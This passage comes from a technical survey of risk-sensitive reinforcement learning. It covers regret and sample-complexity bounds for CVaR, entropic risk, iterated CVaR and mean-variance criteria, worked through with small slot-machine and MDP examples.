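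- After a reward of 0, the remaining budget is 1.5. The safe action leaves a shortfall of 1, and the risky one leaves 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 on average, so the agent takes the risk.
- After a reward of 1, the remaining budget is 0.5. The safe action leaves nothing, and the risky one leaves 0.125 on average, so the agent plays safe.

The expected shortfall from the start is 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875, so the CVaR formula gives 1.5 − 0.1875/0.25 = 0.75, as in the table. Repeating the calculation for other starting budgets gives no higher value.

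Wang, Liang and colleagues also tested learning algorithms on this problem. An optimistic algorithm with a budget reached an average CVaR of 0.75. Versions that used neural networks settled near 0.5, the best score without memory, after about 2,000 steps and reached 0.75 only after about 8,000. Anyone who stopped training at the first plateau would have missed the better policy.

The learner can also keep the record by adding up costs instead of subtracting rewards. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, do this for a broad class of static risk measures. They assume that the learner can sample any action in any state, so it doesn't have to reach rare states by acting. Their general upper bound is of order SAH⁴C²/ε² samples, where C measures how strongly the risk formula can magnify a change in the total cost. C is 1 for the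 mean and 1/τ for CVaR, so at τ = 0.05 the bound is 400 times larger for CVaR, even though the learner can sample every state directly. Much of the increase in samples that CVaR needs therefore comes from estimating the tail rather than reaching it, although the bandit lower bound establishes only a factor of 20.

### Exploring with the budget

CVaR-UCBVI, also from Wang, Kallus and Sun, combines the budget with the backward planning of UCB-VI. In each episode it does the following:

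1. It estimates the transition probabilities from its counts of past visits.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates the expected final shortfall for every state, remaining budget and action. It subtracts a bonus that is large for rarely tried actions, and picks the action with the smallest result.
3. It inserts the estimated shortfall from the starting state into the CVaR formula and chooses the starting budget with the highest value.
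4. It plays the episode, subtracting each reward from the budget, and adds the observed transitions to its data.

As in the bandit, underestimating the shortfall means overestimating the CVaR, so the learner explores parts of the environment where the tail might be milder than it looks.

Adding the budget makes the state space much larger, but the learner doesn't need to explore the new dimension because it knows the reward distributions and how each reward changes the budget. A visit to a state at any remaining budget therefore gives information about transitions from that state at every other budget. The simplest form of the bonus is the same for all budgets.

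The extra dimension increases computation. To avoid planning for infinitely many budgets, the algorithm can round rewards up to multiples of a small number η. This adds at most KHη/τ to the regret, and the running time grows as S²AHK/η². If η = 1/K, the added regret is at most H/τ, but the running time grows as K³.

### How the upper bound came down

*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) had already used optimism to learn CVaR policies. Its method moves some probability from the lower tail of each estimated return distribution to the upper tail. The paper proves that the method converges in the long run when evaluating a policy in a small problem, but gives no regret bound.

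Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved the first regret bound in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm adds an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. It reduces the estimated probability of every real transition by a margin of error and assigns the removed probability to the imaginary state. Poorly explored actions then appear to lead to the imaginary state, so the agent tries them. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, the regret bound is of order √(S³AHK)/τ.

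This rate has the best possible dependence on K but is loose in S, H and τ. Bastani and colleagues attributed part of the excess to removing the same margin from every transition, and suggested that a more careful construction would help. CVaR-UCBVI instead adds a bonus to the value of each action. With Hoeffding's inequality, this reduces the bound to √(SAHK)/τ.

Replacing the Hoeffding bonus with a Bernstein bonus also removes the factor of √H. The new bonus depends on how much the expected shortfall varies between possible next states. Over an episode, the variances at each step sum to at most the variance of the final shortfall, which is at most 1 because returns lie between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore √(SAK)/τ.

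Replacing 1/τ with 1/√τ calls for the variance to be about τ, as it is in the bandit. Wang, Kallus and Sun could prove this only by showing that the chosen budget is close to the true threshold of the worst fraction τ. To show that, they assumed that every policy's return has a continuous distribution whose density stays above a positive minimum. This assumption excludes all three slot machines and any other problem with finitely many possible returns.

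The assumption is there because some thresholds can't be identified from data. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, the threshold of the worst half of outcomes is 0, but the median of an odd number of flips is 1 half the time, no matter how many flips the learner makes. Wang, Kallus and Sun left open whether a proof could avoid identifying the threshold.

Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, found such a proof for the same algorithm. A starting budget of 0 always has zero shortfall, so it gives a CVaR estimate of 0. The algorithm chooses the budget b with the highest estimate, so its estimate must be at least 0:

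b − (estimated shortfall)/τ ≥ 0.

The estimated shortfall is therefore at most τb, which is at most τ. The true expected shortfall can exceed the estimate only by the estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the shortfall itself, and its variance is at most its mean. The variance is therefore at most τ plus the estimation error, whether or not b is the right threshold.

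Gamble with τ = 0.1 shows why this is enough. Every b from 0 to 0.8 is equally good, so there is no single threshold to find. Even at b = 0.8, the shortfall is 0.8 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, so its variance is about 0.058, which is below 0.1.

The last column of the table compares each leading term with the lower bound √(SAK/τ) for 100 states, 20 steps and τ = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

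| Result | Returns covered | Leading term | Multiple of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | General | √(S³AHK)/τ | 2,000 |
| Wang, Kallus and Sun, Hoeffding bonus | General | √(SAHK)/τ | 20 |
| Wang, Kallus and Sun, Bernstein bonus | General | √(SAK)/τ | 4.5 |
| Wang, Kallus and Sun, Bernstein bonus | Continuous, density above a minimum | √(SAK/τ) | 1 |
| Chen | General | √(SAK/τ) | 1 |

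The comparison is a little unfair to Bastani and colleagues, whose algorithm also learns the reward distributions. They attribute a factor of √S in their bound to errors in estimating these distributions.

### When the leading term takes over

Chen's full bound has two further terms. Up to constants and logarithms, regret is at most

√(SAK/τ) + SAHK^(1/4)/τ + S²AH/τ.

The extra terms grow more slowly with K, but they still contain 1/τ and higher powers of the problem's size. Chen calculates that the first term dominates only when K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/τ² and S³AH²/τ. For a tiny problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and τ = 0.05, the first threshold is 1.6 billion episodes. With τ = 1, it would be 4 million. The constants and logarithms would raise both figures considerably.

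These numbers describe what the proof guarantees, and the algorithm may work well much sooner. But they limit what "optimal" means here, because even in a very small problem, someone who wants to control the worst 5% of outcomes over a million episodes can't rely on the guarantee having reached its final rate.

### Unknown rewards and larger problems

CVaR-UCBVI also relies on the assumption of known rewards, which lets it avoid exploring the budget. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that never sees numerical rewards. After each episode, a person says whether it was better or worse than a fixed reference episode, and an adversary may reverse up to C of the K answers. The learner gives less weight to the comparisons it is most uncertain about, because a false answer there would do the most damage.

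If the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret is at most of order

(d/κ)√(K/τ) + dC/(κτ),

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ measures how informative the comparisons are. Honest but noisy answers cost a factor of 1/√τ, while reversed ones cost 1/τ. CVaR can give a single bad episode up to 1/τ times its ordinary weight, and the adversary can concentrate its lies on exactly those episodes. At τ = 0.05, the penalty for each reversed answer is 20 times as large as for the mean. If the transitions are unknown as well, the bound gains a term of order (H/τ)(SA + S√(AK)), so the better dependence on τ disappears even when every answer is honest.

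Another limitation is that tables of visit counts are useless if the agent rarely sees the same state twice. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a learned model of the environment. In a low-rank MDP, the probability of moving to a new state is the inner product of two lists of d numbers, one for the current state and action and one for the new state. The learner starts without either list, but it has a set of candidate models that includes the true one.

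Their algorithm, ELA, follows its current policy and budget for part of an episode, takes one or two random actions, and records where they lead. It fits the model that makes the recorded transitions most likely, then plans with a bonus for actions whose descriptions differ from those it has already tried. It finds a policy whose CVaR is within ε of the best in about H⁷A²d⁴/(τ²ε²) episodes, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate models. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so it holds even if there are infinitely many. However, it again grows as 1/τ², compared with 1/τ in the lower bound. The running time of an efficient version of the planner includes a factor of 1/τ⁶, which is 64 million at τ = 0.05.

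A more general approach runs an existing optimistic algorithm for the mean on states that include the budget. Wang, Liang and colleagues prove that the resulting CVaR regret is at most 1/τ times the original algorithm's regret bound on the enlarged problem. The result covers some environments where most of what the agent observes is irrelevant to its choices, such as the background in a camera image. The bound then depends on the size of the part the agent can influence, if the total reward can take only finitely many values. Chen's argument improves the leading factor to 1/√τ for algorithms whose regret falls when the shortfall varies little, again without assuming continuous returns.

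Simpler methods are easier to run but explore less deliberately. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) includes a version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without first learning transition probabilities. It tracks the budget on a grid and uses each observed transition to update the values for every budget. It explores by occasionally picking a random action instead of the one that looks best. This could be very slow in a problem like the combination lock.

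## Risk judged at every step and exponential penalties

The CVaR algorithms above use static risk, whereas iterated risk reapplies the formula at every step to the rewards still to come. Static risk can lead an agent to abandon its plan partway through an episode. Iterated risk avoids this, but it can make the agent plan as if a run of bad luck were certain, and learning can then require much more data.

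### Keeping to a plan

The two-step example from the discussion of budgets shows the problem. With τ = 0.25, the best plan at the start is to take the risk after a first reward of 0 and play safe after a first reward of 1. This plan has a CVaR of 0.75.

Suppose the first reward is 0 and the agent applies the same formula to what remains. The safe action scores 0.5, its guaranteed reward. The risky action gives 1.5 three times out of four, but it scores 0 because the worst quarter of its outcomes are all zeros. The agent therefore switches to the safe action. If it always reconsiders like this, it never takes the risk, and its CVaR judged from the start is only 0.5.

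*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) calls this inconsistent rule fixed CVaR and describes two alternatives. Precommitted CVaR changes τ during the episode so that the agent keeps judging risk as it did at the start. In the example, the worst quarter of all episodes can be drawn entirely from the half that began with a 0, so after a 0 the agent should consider the worst half of the remaining outcomes. The risky action then scores 0.75, and the agent keeps to its plan. CVaR-UCBVI's budget serves the same purpose.

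The other alternative, nested or iterated CVaR, keeps τ the same but changes what the formula applies to:

score of an action = its reward + CVaR of the next state's best score.

This is a Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow. The agent can solve it backwards from the last step without remembering past rewards. In the example, the agent plans to play safe after either reward, and does so.

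This consistency can make the agent very cautious. Iterated CVaR gives the plan with a static CVaR of 0.75 a score of 0, although only one episode in eight returns 0. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) gives a medical example with costs instead of rewards, where death costs 1 and a full cure costs 0. One treatment has two possible setbacks, each with probability 0.05. A single setback leaves a cost of 0.4, and both together are fatal, which happens to one patient in 400. With τ = 0.05, the static CVaR of the cost is 0.43. The iterated CVaR is 1, the same as for certain death, because the setback at each step makes up exactly the worst 5% of outcomes there. An agent using iterated CVaR would so prefer a treatment that always leaves a cost of 0.9, although the expected cost of the first treatment is only about 0.04.

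Du and colleagues compare this treatment with another whose setbacks have probability 0.01, and conclude that minimizing static CVaR would lead to the more dangerous one. That conclusion rests on a miscount, because only about 2% of the other treatment's outcomes involve any loss. Its static CVaR is therefore 0.2, not 0.501, and it is better under both criteria. The criteria do lead to different choices in the two-step example, and the paper's advice on when to use each still seems reasonable: static CVaR where bad outcomes are merely expensive, as in finance, and iterated CVaR where a catastrophe at any stage is unacceptable, as when an unmanned helicopter flies near workers.

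### Weighing outcomes exponentially

Entropic risk is the main exception to the conflict between static risk and consistent planning. For a return X, it is

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)].

A negative β makes the agent risk-averse, because low returns then have the largest exponentials. A positive β makes it risk-seeking. (Some papers use the opposite sign.) When β is close to 0, the formula is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. Unlike CVaR, it takes every outcome into account. Each of the three slot machines is best for some value of β:

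| Machine | β = −5 | β near 0 (the mean) | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gamble | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Lottery | 0.31 | 0.335 | 0.85 |

Exponentials turn sums into products, so a reward r that the agent has already received multiplies the exponential of every possible future return by the same number, exp(βr), and cannot change which action is best. In the two-step example, an agent with β = −1 takes the risk after either first reward, and one with β = −3 plays safe after either. Static and iterated entropic risk are therefore the same in episodes without discounting. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that, among criteria based on a utility function, only the entropic family is consistent in this way.

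Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bounds for entropic risk in MDPs with unknown transitions. Their algorithm RSVI plans backwards through the episode, as UCB-VI does, but estimates exponentials:

1. For each state and action, it averages exp(β × (reward + estimated value of the next state)) over past visits.
2. It adds a bonus to this average if β is positive, and subtracts the bonus if β is negative.
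3. It takes the logarithm, divides by β, and cuts off any estimate above the highest return still possible.
4. It plays the action with the highest estimate.

When β is negative, subtracting the bonus is optimistic because lowering the average exponential raises the estimated return. With β = −1, for example, a return of 2 has an exponential of 0.135, while a return of 3 has one of 0.050. A second algorithm, RSQ, applies the same idea to Q-learning and updates its estimates after every step, so it doesn't need to store past transitions.

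In units of reward, the bonus is proportional to (e^(|β|H) − 1)/|β|. With |β| = 1, H = 10 and per-step rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is about 22,000, although no return can exceed 10. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of states, the learner must visit a state-action pair almost five million times before the bonus falls below 10.

### Why rare episodes cost so much

Fei and colleagues prove that some exponential cost is unavoidable. Let T = KH be the total number of steps. For large K and H, every algorithm whose regret grows as √T has, on some problem, an expected regret of at least order

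((e^(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|) · √(T log T).

The regret in one episode can never exceed H, so the exponential factor isn't an effect of units. A learner that makes no progress has a regret of at most KH, so a √T bound with an exponential factor is useful only after exponentially many episodes.

The proof uses a two-armed bandit. In the risk-averse version, each arm pays H except for rare failures, when it pays 0, and the worse arm fails with probability e^(−|β|H). With β = −1 and H = 10, that is about one pull in 22,000. In the average of e^(β × payoff), a failure counts as e^0 = 1 and a success as e^(−10), so the rare failures contribute about as much as all the successes together.

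Halving the failure rate would raise the arm's entropic value from 9.31 to 9.59, but its mean by only about 0.0002. To find this improvement, the learner has to detect a difference in how often a very rare failure occurs. In 200,000 pulls of each arm, one would fail about nine times on average and the other four or five. For a risk-seeking learner, the rare event is instead a reward of H, and the learner has to find out which arm gives it slightly more often.

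The exponent in the lower bound follows from the same reasoning as in the CVaR bandit, with e^(−|β|H) in place of τ. After K pulls, differences in failure probability smaller than about √(e^(−|β|H)/K) remain hidden. The entropic formula magnifies such a difference by about e^(|β|H)/|β|. Over K rounds, the loss is of order

K × √(e^(−|β|H)/K) × e^(|β|H)/|β| = e^(|β|H/2) √K/|β|.

### Closing the exponential gap

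The 2020 upper bounds were far above this. They contained the factor (e^(3|β|H²) − 1)/(|β|H²), which is about 10^128 for |β| = 1 and H = 10. The H² arose because the analysis took logarithms at each of the H steps to convert exponentials back to ordinary values, and each conversion could magnify errors by a factor of e^(|β|H).

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the repeated conversions by leaving everything in exponential form:

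exp(β × value of an action) = exp(β × reward) × average of exp(β × value of the next state).

The right-hand side is an ordinary average, so errors no longer multiply in the same way. The new algorithms also use a bonus that shrinks towards the end of the episode as well as with repeated visits. Their regret is at most of order

((e^(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H)) · √(H⁴S²AK),

up to logarithms. For |β| = 1 and H = 10, the exponential factor falls from 10^128 to about 2,200. The exponent is still twice that of the lower bound.

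An algorithm with a worse worst-case bound can still perform better in practice. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Xu, Gao and He, 2023) analyses a more general algorithm whose bound for entropic risk still contains e^(|β|H²/4), but the algorithm could outperform the 2021 algorithms on randomly generated MDPs.

Essakine and Vernade closed the corresponding gap for the number of episodes needed to find a good policy. Converting the best regret bounds into such a guarantee gave a factor of e^(2|β|H). Essakine and Vernade replaced H with G, the largest total reward that can occur in any single episode, and proved that some problems require at least order

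SAH · e^(|β|G)/(β²ε²) · ln(1/δ)

episodes when ε is small and |β|G is large. As β approaches 0, their exact bound becomes SAH³/ε², the familiar rate for the mean. Their algorithm, Entropic-BPI, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and, for risk-seeking agents, a further factor of at most e^(2β). It works with exponentials throughout, and its bonuses reflect how much the exponentials actually vary rather than only their possible range. In the two-arm example, the possible range is large but the variance is tiny because failures are so rare. Ignoring this had caused the extra exponential factor.

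Stating the bound in G instead of H can make it much smaller. In a combination lock with 20 steps and a single reward of 1 at the end, G is 1. With |β| = 1, the exponential factor is e, or about 2.7, whereas a bound stated in H would give e^20, or about 485 million. Even a bound in G can overstate the difficulty, because adding a guaranteed reward to every step raises G without changing the comparison between policies. A learner that knows the rewards can therefore subtract the guaranteed part first.

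The same exponential penalty appears in problems without a fixed end, where a discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* left a gap between e^(|β|/(1−γ)) in the lower bound and the square of that factor in the upper bound, even for a learner that can sample any action in any state. With γ = 0.9 and |β| = 1, these factors are about 22,000 and 485 million. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) reduced the exponential gap to a polynomial one.

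The difficulty lies in estimating how often rare events happen. Exploration alone can't explain why this learner needs exponentially many samples, since it doesn't have to find its way to rare states. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) prove in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* that a learner working from a fixed dataset, which doesn't explore at all, also needs exponentially many samples in the worst case.

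### Dangerous states that are hard to reach

With iterated CVaR, reaching the rare states is a problem as well. Du and colleagues' algorithm for this criterion, ICVaR-RM, resembles UCB-VI. For each state and action, it adds together the reward, the CVaR of the next state's estimated value, and a bonus of

(H/τ) · √(L/n),

where n is the number of past visits and L is a logarithmic term. The bonus grows as 1/τ because CVaR can magnify estimation errors by that much, as in the static case.

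Their lower bound uses a chain of states. In a simplified version, the agent moves from each of the first four states to the next with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. In the fifth state, it must choose an action. Most actions have a probability of 0.05 of leading to a bad state, which gives a reward of 0.2 per step. For the best action, this probability is 0.04. Otherwise, every action leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.8 per step.

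Only one episode in 10,000 reaches the fifth state, and choosing the best action there changes the result of about one episode in a million. But with τ = 0.05, the worst 5% of outcomes at each earlier state all move the agent further along the chain. The iterated criterion therefore scores the whole policy as if the agent were certain to reach the fifth state, and choosing the best action there raises the score from 0.2 to 0.32 per remaining step.

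The learner's regret stays high in every episode until it learns the right action, but it gets a chance to try one only once in 10,000 episodes. Let w be the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state at a given step. Du and colleagues prove that regret on chains like this is at least of order

H√(AK/(τw)).

With τ = 0.05 and w = 0.0001, the factor 1/√(τw) is about 447, compared with about 4.5 for the corresponding factor 1/√τ in static CVaR. Optimism can direct the agent towards the chain, but it can't increase the probability of the transitions along it.

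ICVaR-RM's regret is at most of order

min(1/√w, 1/√(τ^(H−1))) · HS√(HAK)/τ,

up to logarithms. The second term inside the minimum limits the damage when w is extremely small. At each transition, CVaR can multiply the weight of a next state by at most 1/τ, so after H − 1 transitions it can have multiplied the weight of a state by at most 1/τ^(H−1). This limit is of little comfort in long episodes. For H = 10 and τ = 0.05, its square root is about 716,000.

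Du and colleagues also ran ICVaR-RM on small problems in which one action nearly always led to a reward of 0.4, while the others led to 1 or 0 with equal probability. Over 10,000 episodes, it had much lower regret than an algorithm for the mean and one for entropic risk. However, we can learn little about exploration from this comparison, because an algorithm that successfully maximises the mean will choose the risky actions, which have the higher mean but are penalised by iterated CVaR.

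Xu and colleagues give a lower bound that doesn't depend on w. For any algorithm, some MDP with transitions that vary from step to step causes a regret of at least order

H√(SAHK/τ).

This bound applies even when no reachable state is especially rare and, unlike Du and colleagues' bound, includes the number of states. It is much weaker for chains, where w can be tiny. Xu and colleagues also use a smaller bonus than ICVaR-RM and, when τ is below about 0.38, improve its worst-case upper bound by a factor of H², to order S√(AK)/τ^((H+1)/2).

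Xu and colleagues' upper and lower bounds differ by a factor exponential in H. For iterated CVaR, a second example from Du and colleagues explains most of this gap. It forces a regret of order √(AK/τ^(H−1)), so the exponential growth with episode length comes from the criterion itself. The upper bound exceeds this lower bound by only about a factor of S/τ.

### One family of criteria

The mean, CVaR and risk-averse entropic risk all belong to a family called optimized certainty equivalents. Each member has the form

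max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] },

where u is a utility function. Xu and colleagues interpret X as an uncertain future income and b as the part of it that someone spends now. The person then receives the remainder, X − b, which may be negative, and u says how much it is worth. The function u must never decrease, and gains must become no more valuable as they grow. It also has u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero, or a kink there with slopes on either side of 1. With u equal to t/τ for losses and 0 for gains, this is the formula for CVaR as a threshold minus a shortfall.

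The utility function largely determines how much exploration the learner needs. In Xu and colleagues' algorithm, the bonus is proportional to the size of u at the largest loss still possible. The table gives this size for a loss of 10:

| Criterion | u(t) | Size of u(−10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | 10 |
| Mean–variance | t − t²/2, constant above t = 1 | 60 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.05 | t/0.05 for losses, 0 for gains | 200 |
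| Entropic risk, β = −1 | 1 − e^(−t) | 22,025 |
| Worst possible outcome | −∞ for losses, 0 for gains | infinite |

A more risk-averse agent therefore gets a larger bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, because it needs more evidence to rule out rare losses.

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study iterated versions of these criteria. They assume that the learner can sample every action in every state. Their algorithm does this equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves the Bellman equation for the estimated model. To find a policy within ε of the best, it needs at most about

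SA · u(−1/(1−γ))²/(ε²(1−γ)⁴)

samples, up to constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10, so the table's last column enters this bound squared. According to this bound, CVaR at τ = 0.05 again needs 400 times as many samples as the mean, and entropic risk at β = −1 needs almost five million times as many.

### When no number of samples is enough

The last row of the table has no finite bound. A criterion is PAC-learnable if some algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability in every MDP of a given size, using a number of samples fixed in advance. Mortensen and Talebi prove that an iterated optimized certainty equivalent is PAC-learnable exactly when its utility u is finite everywhere. The only exceptions are utilities that are infinitely negative for some losses but still reduce the criterion to the ordinary mean, which is PAC-learnable.

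The simplest failing case has u(t) = −∞ for every loss and 0 otherwise. If b is even slightly above the lowest possible value of X, there is some chance of a loss, and the expression becomes −∞. The best b is therefore that lowest value, and the criterion equals the worst possible outcome, however unlikely.

Consider a starting state with a single action. With probability p, it leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise to a bad state that gives 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, reaching the good state is worth 9 from the start. If p is exactly 1, every criterion in the table gives the starting state a value of 9. Now suppose that p is 0.999999, so the action fails once in a million attempts. The value falls by

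- 0.000009 under the mean,
- 0.00018 under CVaR with τ = 0.05,
- 0.02 under entropic risk with β = −1,
- 9 under the worst possible outcome.

The first three losses shrink to zero as failures become rarer. The last remains 9 until failures are impossible, and then disappears at once.

No sample of successes can show that a failure is impossible. Mortensen and Talebi show that an algorithm with error probability δ cannot be right about both cases if it takes at most

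ln(1/(2δ))/ln(1/p)

samples. With δ = 0.05 and one failure in a million attempts, this is about 2.3 million samples. With one failure in a billion, it is 2.3 billion. Whatever number of samples the designer fixes in advance, some nonzero failure rate is too low for that number to detect.

Choosing a policy is no easier than estimating its value. Suppose one action always succeeds and another very occasionally fails. The learner will usually see only successes from both, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess loses the full 9.

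Mortensen and Talebi note that the result also applies to static versions of these criteria, because the example has only one uncertain step. The result does not rule out guarantees that depend on the smallest transition probability, such as the one Du and colleagues prove for learning the policy with the best worst case.

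## Risk in what the learner earns along the way

The CVaR and entropic criteria evaluate a policy by the returns an agent gets if it keeps following that policy. But a learner keeps changing its behavior, which can add variation to its rewards. Suppose one machine always gives a reward of 0.5 and another always gives 0.3. Neither machine carries any risk, but a learner that alternates between them gets rewards that vary. Their mean is 0.4 and each reward is 0.1 away from it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.01.

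*Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* calls this exploration risk. It matters when each reward has consequences as it arrives. A fund manager may lose clients after a bad month even if the year ends well. In a clinical trial, a treatment that works consistently may be preferable to one that works better on average but harms some patients, who gain nothing from the others' recovery.

### Variance within one run

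The paper scores the learner's stream of rewards by its mean–variance,

variance − ρ × mean,

where lower is better and ρ sets how much variance the learner will accept for a higher mean. Harry Markowitz proposed this trade-off in 1952 for choosing investments. Regret is the gap between the learner's score and that of the best single arm, multiplied here by the number of rounds T to make it comparable with ordinary regret.

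When the learner mostly pulls the best arm, each pull of another arm adds about Δ + Γ² to the learner's regret, where Δ is the difference between the two arms' mean–variances and Γ is the difference between their means. The Γ² term is the exploration risk, and it is zero if the means are equal.

The paper's first algorithm, MV-LCB, is optimistic like UCB, but it subtracts the bonus because lower scores are better, then pulls the arm with the lowest result. This works well if one arm is clearly best, but it can fail badly when arms tie. If ρ = 0, only variance counts, so the machines that always pay 0.5 and 0.3 are equally good. MV-LCB keeps exploring both, pulling them equally often, so the variance of its rewards stays at 0.01 and its regret over a million rounds is 10,000.

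The second algorithm, ExpExp, pulls all arms equally often for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the one that looks best. With two arms and a million rounds, it explores for about 3,440 rounds. On the same two machines, it pulls the one it later abandons about 1,720 times, and each pull adds 0.04 to the regret, for a total of about 69. The inconclusive comparison does no harm, because either machine is fine as long as the learner stops switching.

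Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, determined the slowest rate at which regret can grow. On a fixed problem with a unique best arm, that rate is log T, the same as for the mean, and MV-LCB achieves it. In the worst case, it is T^(2/3), compared with √T for the mean, and exploring for a fixed period achieves it.

The difference comes from the Γ² term. Distinguishing two arms takes about 1/Δ² pulls. If only the mean matters, each of these pulls adds Δ to the regret, for a total of 1/Δ, while committing to the wrong arm adds ΔT. These amounts are equal when Δ is 1/√T, which gives a regret of √T. Under mean–variance, each exploratory pull also adds Γ², which can stay large however small Δ is. Exploration then adds about 1/Δ² in total, which equals ΔT when Δ is T^(−1/3), and the regret is T^(2/3).

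Vakili and Zhao left open whether one algorithm can achieve both rates without retuning. A fixed exploration period must last only slightly more than log T rounds to do well on an easy problem, but about T^(2/3) rounds to be safe on a hard one.

Low variance within a run doesn't make the final total predictable. Suppose one arm always pays 0 and another always pays 1. If a learner alternates between them, its rewards have a variance of 0.25 in every run, but its total is always the same. If it instead picks an arm at random and sticks to it, its rewards don't vary within a run, but its total is either 0 or the maximum possible. Vakili and Zhao point out that someone saving for retirement may care mainly about the final sum, while an investor worried about volatility cares about the fluctuations along the way.

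Mean–variance also penalises unusually high payoffs. Lottery, the machine that pays 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0.3, never pays less than a machine that always pays 0.3. Yet with ρ = 0.1, Lottery scores −0.010 and the constant machine scores −0.030, which ranks the constant machine higher because lower scores are better. This is a good reason to consider other formulas.

### Criteria on the empirical distribution

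*A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria* (Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi, 2018) studies criteria that depend on how often each reward occurred but not on the order. These include mean–variance, CVaR, entropic risk and the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's mean return above some minimum by its standard deviation. The learner maximises the expected value of the criterion, computed on the rewards it received. By contrast, Wang and colleagues bound a regret that adds up the gaps between policies' CVaRs in each episode.

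A drug regulator might prefer a criterion based on the rewards received. Cassel and colleagues imagine a trial in which the drug with the best average result also kills a noticeable share of patients. Applying CVaR to the patients' actual outcomes gives these deaths much more weight.

Under such criteria, even a player who knows every payoff distribution may want to switch arms. With two rounds and any τ up to 0.5, the CVaR of the received rewards is the lower of the two. Suppose a safe arm pays 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and a risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise.

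| Plan | Expected value of the lower reward |
|---|---|
| Cautious twice | 0.625 |
| Bold twice | 0.64 |
| Cautious first, then bold only if the first reward is 1 | 0.65 |

After a reward of 0.5, the cautious machine guarantees that the lower reward stays at 0.5, while the bold one might reduce it to 0. After a reward of 1, the lower reward will be the second one, so the player wants the machine with the higher mean. Cassel and colleagues describe the informed player as starting with the machine that has the highest mean, but in this example the best plan starts with the other one.

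The same thing happens with mean–variance. Vakili and Zhao give an example with ρ = 1 and two normally distributed arms. The first has mean 0 and variance 1, and the second has mean 1 and variance 2.1. The first arm is better on its own, and pulling it twice gives a total score of 1. Switching to the second arm whenever the first reward is at least 0.5 lowers the score to about 0.66, which is an improvement, because the rewards are then closer together and their mean is higher.

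These advantages fade as the number of rounds grows. In Vakili and Zhao's setting, if one arm is strictly best, the total benefit of clever switching stays below a constant however long the player continues. Cassel and colleagues give general conditions under which a simple rule is optimal in the long run:

- The observed rewards of each arm must settle down to its true distribution, and a small change in the distribution must cause only a small change in the score. Some fixed mixture of arms is then optimal.
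- If, in addition, mixing two distributions never gives a higher score than the better of the two, a single arm is optimal.

CVaR meets the second condition. For any threshold b in its formula, a mixture's value is a weighted average of the arms' values, none of which exceeds the best arm's CVaR. With τ = 0.1, the cautious machine has a CVaR of 0.5 and the bold one 0, so in a long game the player should choose the cautious machine almost every time.

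### Learning with few observations

Cassel and colleagues propose U-UCB, an algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest observed score plus a bonus. For the mean, the usual bonus is proportional to c = √((ln t)/N), where t is the current round and N is the number of times the arm has been pulled. For CVaR, the bonus is proportional to the larger of c and c². At round 100, an arm pulled once has c = 2.1 and c² = 4.6, so its CVaR bonus is more than twice its bonus for the mean, ignoring constants. If the arm has been pulled five times by that round, c is below 1 and both bonuses are proportional to c.

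The learner needs the wider bounds because, from a few observations, it can misjudge both the threshold of the worst outcomes and the probability of falling below it. These errors multiply, which produces the square. If all rewards lie in a known range, the threshold can't be far wrong, and the ordinary bonus with a suitable constant is enough.

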